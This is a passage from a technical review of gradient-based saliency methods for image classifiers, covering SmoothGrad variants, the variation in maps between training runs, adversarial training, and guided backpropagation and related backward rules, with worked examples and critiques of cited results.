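The same paper sets out to prove that squared SmoothGrad can reverse the order of two pixels when σ changes. The proof considers two pixels that contribute equally overall, each at a single frequency, and gives a pixel with frequency ω a score proportional to

ω² e^(−cσ²ω²),

where c is a positive constant. With little noise, the factor ω² favours the higher frequency. With more noise, the exponential favours the lower one. Setting the two scores equal shows that frequencies ω₁ < ω₂ change places at

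σ² = 2 ln(ω₂/ω₁) / (c(ω₂² − ω₁²)).

The proof has a flaw, however. Its formula comes from blurring the gradient and then squaring it, whereas squared SmoothGrad squares the gradient of each copy and then averages. For sin(ωx), the average of the squares is actually

(ω²/2)(1 + cos(2ωx) e^(−2ω²σ²)).

With strong noise, this approaches ω²/2 rather than zero, so it is not a band-pass filter. At every noise level in the three-pixel example, x₃ scores between 200 and 400 and x₂ scores between 12.5 and 25, so the order never changes.

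A different example shows that the conclusion is still true. Let f = x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.1), with x₂ = 0. The first pixel has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its squared score is always 1. The second has a slope of 2 when its ReLU is on, so its squared score is 4 times the probability that the noise exceeds 0.1. That score is 0.09 at σ = 0.05, which makes the second pixel look unimportant, and 1.23 at σ = 0.2, which makes it look more important than the first.

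The paper proposes two remedies. The first chooses σ for each image to maximise the match between the filter and the network's frequencies, and the second, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over many noise levels. On the vision transformer, choosing σ per image improved squared SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412 and its deletion score from 0.209 to 0.170, while SpectralLens scored 0.149 on deletion. These results are useful, but the rule for the "optimal" σ relies on the flawed formula, so it has not been shown to extract the most information. SpectralLens does not need the formula, but its map still depends on which noise levels are averaged.

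### How the sign can change in integrated gradients

A second proposition in the paper is about integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. Here σ is the share of the path, measured from the image towards the baseline, over which the gradient is averaged. The proof again assigns a pixel a single frequency. Averaging the pixel's gradient over part of the path produces a product of sine terms that depends on σ, so the sign of its score can change with σ.

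For a function of one input, the average slope over an interval is the change in output divided by the interval's length. For example, let f(x) = (x − 0.6)², with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0.16 at the input, 0.01 halfway along the path and 0.36 at the baseline. Averaging over the half nearest the input gives (0.16 − 0.01)/0.5 = 0.3, while averaging over the whole path gives 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.2.

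The paper concludes that a negative score need not mean a negative contribution, which is right if "contribution" has a meaning independent of the baseline. But the output changes by exactly −0.2 from the baseline to the input, so the sign is correct for that comparison. The proposition is therefore a reason not to interpret a sign without knowing the endpoints, but it isn't evidence that the usual full-path calculation is wrong. SmoothGrad has a similar problem. On a ResNet50, the scores of some pixels changed sign when the noise level changed.

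### Adding noise to the weights

SmoothGrad's noise is much larger than the fluctuations that motivated it. The 2017 plot of unstable derivatives used a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, or 1% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The recommended noise is at least ten times as large. Bykov and colleagues found that this much noise often pushes images across the decision boundary and substantially lowers the classifier's accuracy. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from the steep region near that boundary, and not only because it smooths out small fluctuations.

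Bykov and colleagues' alternative, NoiseGrad, leaves the image unchanged and multiplies each weight in the network by a random number with a mean of 1. It averages the maps from several such networks. They recommend increasing the noise until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy advantage over guessing. For a ten-class model with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, that means a fall to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each. Combining ten noisy images with ten noisy networks requires 100 gradients.

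Adding noise to the weights, as NoiseGrad does, can have a different effect from adding noise to the image, as SmoothGrad does. For ReLU(wx) with w = 1 and x = −0.1, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives a derivative of 0.31. NoiseGrad gives practically 0, because multiplying w by random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 almost never makes it negative, so the unit stays off.

Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The backgrounds carried no information about the class, so a good map should highlight the digit.

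| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Most of the improvement in localisation came from SmoothGrad, and NoiseGrad added little. Adding noise to the weights most clearly improved stability. But stability is easier to achieve when the map describes a group of networks, and that group does not include the network that made the prediction.

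### Noise outside the range of the data

Gaussian noise can also produce impossible pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, a pixel at 0.1 falls below 0 in 31% of the copies, and a black pixel in half of them. Zhou and colleagues found that, at this noise level, about 12.6% of the noisy pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet images were out of range, and every image was affected. They blame these values for the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps even after the average seems to have settled.

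AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, σ is about 0.22 for a pixel at 0.5, 0.045 for one at 0.1, and 0 for one that is fully black or white. This nearly eliminates impossible values, but it makes the smoothing depend on brightness. Two pixels with the same role in the network can get different scores because one is darker, and the map may pick up some of the photograph's own pattern.

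Zhou and colleagues judged AdaptGrad by how its maps look and by four scores, none of which measures how the output changes when pixels are removed. They define "inherent noise" as the probability that noisy values leave the range, so reducing it does not by itself show that out-of-range values caused the grain.

### When an attribution moves

If noise moves a bright spot instead of changing its brightness, averaging spreads the spot out. Suppose half the noisy copies have a spot at position 10 and the other half at position 14. The average contains two spots, each at half strength. With many copies and many positions, the average becomes a broad smear. Essafouri and colleagues argue that this happens in weather forecasting, where they measured the shifts of 10 to 15 km mentioned earlier.

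They give two reasons why noise might move an attribution. In a max-pooling layer, it can change which position receives the gradient. In an attention layer, which lets each part of the input draw on the others, it can change which parts the layer draws on. The first reason probably does not apply to their experiment, because the forecasting network reduces resolution with strided convolutions rather than max-pooling. They have direct evidence of the displacement but not of its cause.

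Their method, WassersteinGrad, averages positions as well as brightness. It takes the absolute value of each noisy gradient map and rescales it to add up to 1, so each map is like the same amount of sand spread differently over the grid. The difference between two maps is the smallest possible sum, over all ways of moving the sand to turn one into the other, of each amount moved times the square of the distance it moves. WassersteinGrad looks for the map with the smallest total difference from all the noisy maps, which is called their Wasserstein barycentre. In the example, this map has a single spot at position 12.

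The barycentre's spot at position 12 would be sharper than the ordinary average, but none of the noisy copies has anything there. Position 12 is a sensible compromise if 10 and 14 are slightly different estimates of one weather front, but it is misleading if they are separate places that matter under different conditions. The ordinary average is at least the gradient of the blurred function, whereas the barycentre generally isn't the gradient of any function.

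Essafouri and colleagues compared the methods on 100 episodes of heavy rain around Paris in 2023, using 20 copies with noise at 20% of the wind's range. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked 1% to 15% of wind values with estimates from their surroundings and counted how often this changed the forecast more than replacing random values did. For forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

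WassersteinGrad was much more stable than SmoothGrad. For forecasts one hour ahead, the paper reports a 21-fold improvement in how stable the map's pattern was under noise, though a smaller test on 25 episodes with the same settings points to an improvement closer to sixfold. WassersteinGrad's maps were also more spread out. On a scale where 0 is perfectly even, their concentration was 0.32 in the smaller test, compared with 0.54 for SmoothGrad in the main test. This counts against a method meant to prevent blurring, although some of the spread comes from an approximation that makes the barycentre quicker to compute.

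A second version multiplies the barycentre by the plain gradient, which restores the sign and gives a more concentrated map. Its faithfulness score for predictions five hours ahead was 0.760. Both versions took almost 15 seconds per map, about twice as long as SmoothGrad. Essafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent noise at every grid point is not physically realistic and suggest using plausible weather disturbances in future work.

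### Choosing and reporting the noise level

A smoothed map shows the output's average sensitivity to each pixel over noisy versions of the photograph. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines SmoothGrad as the expected gradient over a chosen distribution of nearby inputs. Which noise to use, if any, therefore depends on what the user wants to know. The plain gradient is needed to see how the network responds to this exact photograph, even if the result is grainy. To see what the network responds to despite camera noise, the user should add noise that resembles the camera's.

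Many users adjust σ until the map looks right. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptGrad* that people often set it by hand or with a rule of thumb. Choosing σ by the map's appearance is risky because users may favour a clean outline of the object they expect, even if the network relied on something else. Benchmark scores are not a dependable substitute, since tests of SmoothGrad conflict.

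It is safer to fix the noise level σ before looking at the maps, and to show maps at lower and higher levels as well. If a feature stays bright at every level shown, the conclusion does not depend much on σ. If it appears at only one level, the user can report that the network is sensitive to it at that scale, but not that it is important in general.

It also helps to run the classifier on the noisy copies. If half of them no longer receive the original label, much of the map describes how the network responds to images it classifies differently. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* suggests tracking the spread of the predicted probabilities too. In its ImageNet experiment, predictions became less confident as noise increased, but beyond some point they became more confident again and the maps deteriorated. The paper set its maximum noise just below that point.

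One can check whether there are enough copies by splitting them in half and comparing the average map from each half. Differences between the two maps are sampling error, which more copies would reduce. Grain that appears in both maps belongs to the blurred function and would remain.

A published map should come with the value of σ and its units. ImageNet pixel values often run from about −2.12 to 2.64 after the usual rescaling, so a σ of 0.48 is 10% of the range, while a σ of 0.1 is about 2%. Readers also need to know the number of noisy copies, whether out-of-range values were clipped, and whether the method took squares or absolute values before or after averaging.

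## Noise that comes from the trained model

Some grain can remain in a saliency map no matter how many maps from noisy copies of the input one averages. The network may be sensitive to scattered pixels, in which case a grainy map describes it correctly, or the gradient may be large at pixels that had little to do with the output. One way to investigate is to train the same architecture many times and compare the maps.

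### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this changes the maps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image they computed the logit gradient in all 30 networks, then divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it:

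SNR = ‖mean‖ / ‖standard deviation‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels.

This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. If each map is a shared signal plus independent noise, the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps is roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²), or 0.26, where 1 means identical patterns. Woerl and colleagues also show examples, which they picked by hand for their large differences. In one, a photograph of a golf ball, the bright area in a single network's map had almost no overlap with the average map.

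Other attribution methods varied too. These are the ratios on Imagenette:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME (fits a linear model to altered images) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
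| Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Thirty maps of pure noise would score about 1/√30, or 0.18, because their average is not exactly zero, so SHAP's scores are even weaker than they look. The SmoothGrad row, which averages integrated gradients over noisy inputs, is no better than integrated gradients alone, though the averaging helped a little on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM's maps agreed most, but at this resolution its map for a ResNet has only 4 by 4 cells. Standard Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so part of its "signal" may just be overall brightness.

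Random initial weights are only part of the cause. When all the ResNet18 networks started from the same weights, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation must come from the order of the images. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated these causes using pools of 100 networks. They varied the initial weights, the data order or the dropout (which switches off random units during training), and compared the top-ranked features of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most, while on images the three causes differed less. They suggest that chance agreement is more likely in images because images have more features, but two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, regardless of the number of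 features.

Agreement between maps also depends on architecture. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks of each design on Fashion-MNIST and found that maps from wider networks agreed more and maps from deeper ones agreed less. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. The effect of depth resembles gradient shattering, but the comparison here is between networks given the same input rather than between inputs to one network. Smooth activations did not solve the problem, since the VGG19 networks in the table used a smooth version of ReLU.

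Some experiments find smaller differences. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each of several architectures to judge whether images look authentic. Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within an architecture, and LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. At the other extreme, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features from biological measurements of heat-stressed corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random choices would. With so few samples, the ranking mostly reflected the initial weights.

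### What an average over networks explains

Averaging over n networks, like averaging over noisy copies, divides independent noise by √n and leaves the shared signal. Woerl and colleagues use this rule to calculate that 30 networks would raise the signal-to-noise ratio 5.5-fold and 50 networks would raise it 7-fold. For the plain gradient of ResNet18, 30 networks would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2.

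The average also has an exact meaning, because averaging and differentiating can again happen in either order:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x) = ∇[(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(x)].

The averaged gradient map is therefore the gradient of an ensemble that averages the networks' logits. It would be the right map for a hospital that used all 30 networks together. If the hospital uses only one, the average may hide a quirk of that network that caused a misdiagnosis.

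Woerl and colleagues mainly want to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. Averaging maps across networks makes sense for that purpose because it reduces the influence of any one network's quirks. But it does not remove the influence of the architecture or the training settings, and it can blend separate strategies. If half the networks recognise a dog by its ears and half by its tail, the average shows both at half strength, although no network relies on both. Apicella and colleagues advise publishing any averaged map with a measure of the spread across networks, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature ranks near the top.

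### Training against small changes

Another approach is to train a network that is less sensitive to speckle. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the altered image. If no input may change by more than ε, the loss L rises by at most about

ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

because the worst change moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Adversarial training therefore discourages large sums of absolute derivatives, including sums of many faint ones.

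Faint speckle can have a large effect. Suppose the derivative is 0.01 or −0.01 at each of the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph. Changing every input by 1/255, one step of ordinary 8-bit colour, can raise the loss by about 5.9 if all the changes push the same way. If their directions are random, the typical effect is only about 0.015. A network can thus be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack. (Both figures assume that the gradient stays the same over the step, which may not hold in a ReLU network.)

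*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared the plain gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet images. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks showed visible structure, such as the outline of a goblet, while those of the ordinary networks looked like noise. The rank correlation between maps made before and after adding random noise to the image was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks, so the ordinary networks' average correlation was at most about 0.03. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50.

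Bansal and colleagues present the visible structure as a new observation, but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with noticing it earlier, and also offer an explanation. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and most random changes lead away from that part. The gradient has one component along the directions in which photographs vary and another at right angles to them. For very small random noise, the second component's share of the squared gradient equals its share of the network's response to the noise. If the components have lengths 3 and 4, changes that do not resemble natural variation account for 16/25, or 64%, of the response.

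This result implies that a gradient follows the structure of photographs exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to unnatural changes. Srinivas and colleagues found this insensitivity in networks trained by several methods, including adversarial training and penalizing the size of the gradient. They also found that too much robustness can harm both accuracy and the maps.

### Adding a blur inside the network

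*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, the network blurs each feature map with a fixed 3 by 3 filter, mixes the channels with a learned 1 by 1 convolution, and adds the result to the unblurred feature map. The blur is part of the forward pass, so the saliency map is still the true gradient of the network that makes the prediction.

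They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and scored the maps on 1,000 images from each that all three versions classified correctly. These are the results for plain gradients:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
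| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
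| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all of the score. Adversarial training raised sparsity considerably on two datasets but barely on Imagenette. Maps also changed less when random noise was added to the image, and the blur reduced this change further.

Output-side instability is the change in the map divided by the change in the logits, measured for small changes to the image that leave the predicted class the same. Adversarial training made this score worse, and the blur reversed only part of that effect. But the score may be misleading here, because adversarial training tends to reduce the change in the logits. If the logits change half as much as before and the map changes three quarters as much, the score rises by half even though the map has become more stable.

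The faithfulness score measures how much replacing the top-ranked pixels with estimates from the surrounding pixels lowers the output. The blur raised the score for plain gradients, most clearly on Imagenette, where it also lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points. For integrated gradients, the blur lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. Comparisons between networks are also hard to interpret, since a network can score well because its output collapses easily when pixels are missing.

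Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the added blur. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the blurred network's map the easiest to understand.

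The students therefore reported the least trust in the ordinary networks, which were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on these datasets. They didn't know which network had produced which map. The study shows that people prefer cleaner maps, but it didn't test whether the maps helped them understand the networks well enough to predict their behaviour or find their mistakes.

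### How the last layer changes the map

Even a small part of training can change a map a great deal. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final layer. They used either cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one class among many, or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

Cross-entropy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, so it leaves part of the final layer undetermined. Suppose the logits of two classes are 2x₁ and 2x₂. Adding 5x₃ to both leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but the gradient of the first logit goes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 5). The map now shows x₃ as the most important feature, although x₃ has no influence on the choice between the classes.

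Gairola and colleagues showed this with two final layers that give identical predictions. In the grid version of the pointing game, LRP maps scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other. Binary cross-entropy prevents such shifts because raising the logits of absent classes increases the loss. With a ResNet-50, switching to binary cross-entropy raised the LRP score from 52% to 92% for one pretraining method and from 19% to 51% for another. Scores for gradient × input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

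For a network trained with cross-entropy, subtracting the average gradient across the classes from each class's gradient removes the shared part without retraining. Shrikumar and colleagues suggested a similar step for contributions to softmax outputs. In the example, the average is (1, 1, 5), so the first class's gradient becomes (1, −1, 0).

### Is the noise real?

Since the derivative is exact, speckle in a plain gradient map shows how the output would respond to a sufficiently small change in the input. Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity matters for larger changes and whether it explains much about the prediction.

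Adversarial training supports the view that the network really is brittle. Speckle that looks like harmless noise can let a coordinated change to the input overturn a prediction, and training against such changes removes much of the speckle. Mehrpanah and colleagues' comparison of activation functions also supports this view. SmoothGrad reduced the graininess score by about 27% in their ReLU network, but by only about 3% in the version with a smooth activation. If the grain came simply from taking a gradient, SmoothGrad should have reduced the score by more in the smoother network.

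The main evidence on the other side comes from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli's *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and trained new networks on the resulting images. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever less than 40% of the image remained. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels did better.

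This is a serious problem for anyone who uses gradients to find informative pixels, but it doesn't show that the gradients describe the network inaccurately. A brittle network could be highly sensitive to pixels that carry little information about the class, and a new network trained on those pixels would do badly.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues made images with two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless pattern. The digit was equally likely to be in either position. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

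A simpler dataset from the same paper shows how this can happen. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. Adding up the first five classifies every example correctly, and the gradient of that sum is 1 for all five, whichever one is nonzero. Changing any of the five would alter the output, but only the nonzero one produced it, so it is a mistake to read the gradient as a measure of contribution. Gradient × input is nonzero only for that number, because the others are 0.

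The variation between training runs is consistent with either view, since each network can be sensitive to its own set of scattered pixels. But it shows that much of the pattern is not information about the dog in the photograph. The shift shared by all the logits is a separate case, because it can change a map without affecting any prediction.

So the speckle usually reflects a real sensitivity, but it is often a poor guide to what produced the output. To test how far the sensitivity extends for a particular map, one can isolate the fine-grained part of the gradient and change the image slightly in that direction. If that part has length g, a step of length s should change the output by about s × g. Increasing s until this estimate fails shows the scale at which the speckle stops describing the network. Testing the same change on a network from a second training run shows whether the sensitivity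 is specific to the first network.

### Why retraining cannot explain the original

Adversarial training, internal blurring and a new final layer can each give a network with clearer maps, but those maps explain the new network, which can differ greatly from the original. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 90.9% of the test images correctly and the one with internal blurring 80.8%, so they must have given different answers on at least 10.1% of the images. On Imagenette, they differed on at least 29.7%. Even where two networks agree on the class, they may rely on different features.

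Smoothing the original network's saliency map can make it even harder to tell apart from the adversarially trained network's map. Bansal and colleagues found that as SmoothGrad used more noisy copies, its maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 increasingly resembled the plain gradient of the adversarially trained one. In one example, their structural similarity rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.74 with 800 copies. Some of the increase may have come from both maps being smooth, but a reader could easily conclude that the networks work in the same way.

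Retraining makes sense if the new network is accurate enough and will replace the old one. The new network's maps then apply to the decisions it makes. Investigating a scan that the old network misread still requires the old weights, even if the map they give is grainy.

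## Backward rules that discard negative signals

Another method produces a clean map with the original weights and only one backward pass. It changes the calculation at each layer of that pass, usually by discarding negative signals. The resulting map often shows a crisp outline of the animal in the photograph where the true gradient shows speckle. However, the outline tends to be the same whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

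### The rules side by side

A ReLU unit with input z outputs a = max(0, z) and, in the backward pass, receives a signal R from the layer above. Four of the rules differ only in when they pass R on.

| Rule | Signal passed on |
|---|---|
| True gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| RectGrad | R if a × R > τ, otherwise 0 |

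RectGrad sets the threshold τ separately in each layer, typically so that only the top 2% of the products a × R exceed it. At the end it multiplies the result by the input and replaces negative values with zero. With τ = 0, it gives the same map as guided backpropagation followed by those two steps.

The z⁺ rule changes the linear layers instead. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that counts only positive contributions when it divides up the output score:

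Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺] Rⱼ.

Here aᵢwᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, and the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop use the same rule.

These are the results for the two-unit network from the start, with τ = 0 for RectGrad:

| Rule | (2, 1), f = 9 | (1, 1.5), f = 1 | (1, 3), f = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | (6, −3) | (7, −4) | (1, −1) |
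| DeconvNet | (6, −3) | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (6, −3) | (6, −3) | (0, 0) |
| RectGrad | (12, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| z⁺ | (9, 0) | (1, 0) | 0/0 |

At (1, 1.5), guided backpropagation discards the signal of −1 that arrives at h₂, so the map omits the inputs' effect through that unit. At (1, 3), only h₂ is active, so the map is blank, even though the output is −2 and both inputs affect it.

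The z⁺ scores add up to the output at the first two inputs, so they satisfy completeness there, but they misrepresent the effect of x₂. At (2, 1), setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 9 to 12, yet x₂ gets a score of zero. At (1, 3), no hidden unit contributes positively, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### The argument for filtering

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, the 2019 paper that introduced RectGrad, makes the best case for discarding signals. It attributes speckle to irrelevant features that pass through ReLU gates. A background pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if some path of open gates connects it to the output. Kim and colleagues found many active units over the background in every convolutional layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

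They then tested whether this activity affected classification. For 100 correctly classified images, they outlined the object by hand or with a mask and zeroed the activations over the background, a few more at a time and in random order. On average, the correct class's logit stayed above the highest other logit throughout, and most images were still classified correctly.

In a second experiment, the same random 10 by 10 pixel patch was pasted into the upper left corner of every training image. A network trained on these images could still recognise the objects, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 74.6% without the patch. The patch could not help distinguish the classes, but the gradient in that area was not zero.

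The patch experiment shows that a large gradient need not mark a feature that distinguishes the classes. It does not establish Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the speckle is uninformative, which would refute the idea that the speckle faithfully describes the network. Suppose a patch pixel p equals 1 in every training image. The functions g(x) and g(x) + 5p − 5 then fit the training data equally well, so a network could learn either. If it learned the second, the derivative of 5 with respect to p would be correct, because altering the patch would change the output.

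The case against the rival explanations is also incomplete. Kim and colleagues interpret abrupt changes in the gradient as a side effect of irrelevant features, but neither experiment separates the two. Mehrpanah and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, because a smooth activation function made a convolutional network's maps much less grainy even though it also lets irrelevant features through. The experiments also don't test saturation, which explains why important pixels look dark. Irrelevant features would explain why unimportant pixels look bright, so both explanations could be right.

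RectGrad seems to find informative pixels. Kim and colleagues blanked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, retrained the network on the remaining pixels, and measured how much accuracy fell. On their scale, where lower is better, RectGrad scored 0.338, DeepLIFT 0.393, guided backpropagation 0.427 and a random ranking 0.444. The plain gradient scored 0.446, no better than the random ranking.

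The threshold τ largely determines what a RectGrad map shows. For photographs of a butterfly, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, because most activations are zero and τ stayed near zero. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the maps showed the butterfly with nearby flowers or grass, and above the 95th they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

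A sharp outline is weak evidence that a saliency map explains the network, because a backward rule can produce one even when the network is untrained. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for a network with one convolutional layer of many random filters, followed by a ReLU and a linear output layer.

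A filter w is active on an image patch y if w · y is positive, so every active filter points at least partly in the direction of the patch. If the filters are random, their components perpendicular to the patch are equally likely to point either way. Guided backpropagation sums the active filters whose output weights v are positive, weighting each filter by its v. Over many filters, the perpendicular components cancel and the components along the patch accumulate.

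If all weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation c, the average contribution of a filter is

(c/√(2π)) × (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖ = (c²/2π) y/‖y‖.

The first factor is the average of v with negative values set to zero. The second is the average length of the filter along the patch, counting inactive filters as zero. The backward pass therefore returns the patch itself, rescaled, and the overlapping patches add up to the image. The proof holds only if all patches have about the same length ‖y‖. Otherwise the backward pass returns a dim patch as strongly as a bright one, which makes the image's contrast more even.

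An example with four active filters shows how guided backpropagation can pull the result towards the input patch. The patch is (1, 0), and the filters have length 1, lie at 22.5°, 67.5°, −22.5° and −67.5° to it, and have output weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. The true gradient is (0, 2.61), at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the last two filters because their weights are negative, and returns (1.31, 1.31), which is 45° from the patch. More filters with random signs would usually bring the result closer to the patch.

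Without the backward ReLU, the image disappears from the saliency map. The true gradient keeps negative output weights, which average out with the positive ones and leave noise. The DeconvNet drops the negative output weights but ignores whether each filter was active, so filters pointing away from the patch cancel those pointing towards it, and it also returns noise in this simple network.

Max-pooling changes the DeconvNet's result because it usually sends the backward signal to an active filter. Pooling therefore roughly replaces the missing forward gate, and the DeconvNet also starts to reconstruct the image. The replacement is imperfect because the largest value in a pooling window can be zero, and an active position receives no signal if another position in its window has a larger value. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

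Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. For a tolerated error of ε and p weights per filter, the theory requires roughly p/ε² filters. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every one of the photograph's 150,528 numbers, so the same error requires about 15 million units. Consistent with this, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction in experiments than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even on a smaller image of 64 by 64 pixels.

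### From random networks to trained ones

Adding random layers changes little, because the signals that reach the first hidden layer still behave like independent random numbers. In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine detail of a cat photograph.

Training removes part of the image from the saliency map. The first layer learns filters that respond to edges, so smooth patches no longer activate it, and higher layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. They tested which layers do the filtering by loading trained weights only up to a certain depth and leaving the rest random. Once all the convolutional layers up to the fifth block had trained weights, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. Training the dense layers above, which the network needs to classify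 anything, made hardly any difference.

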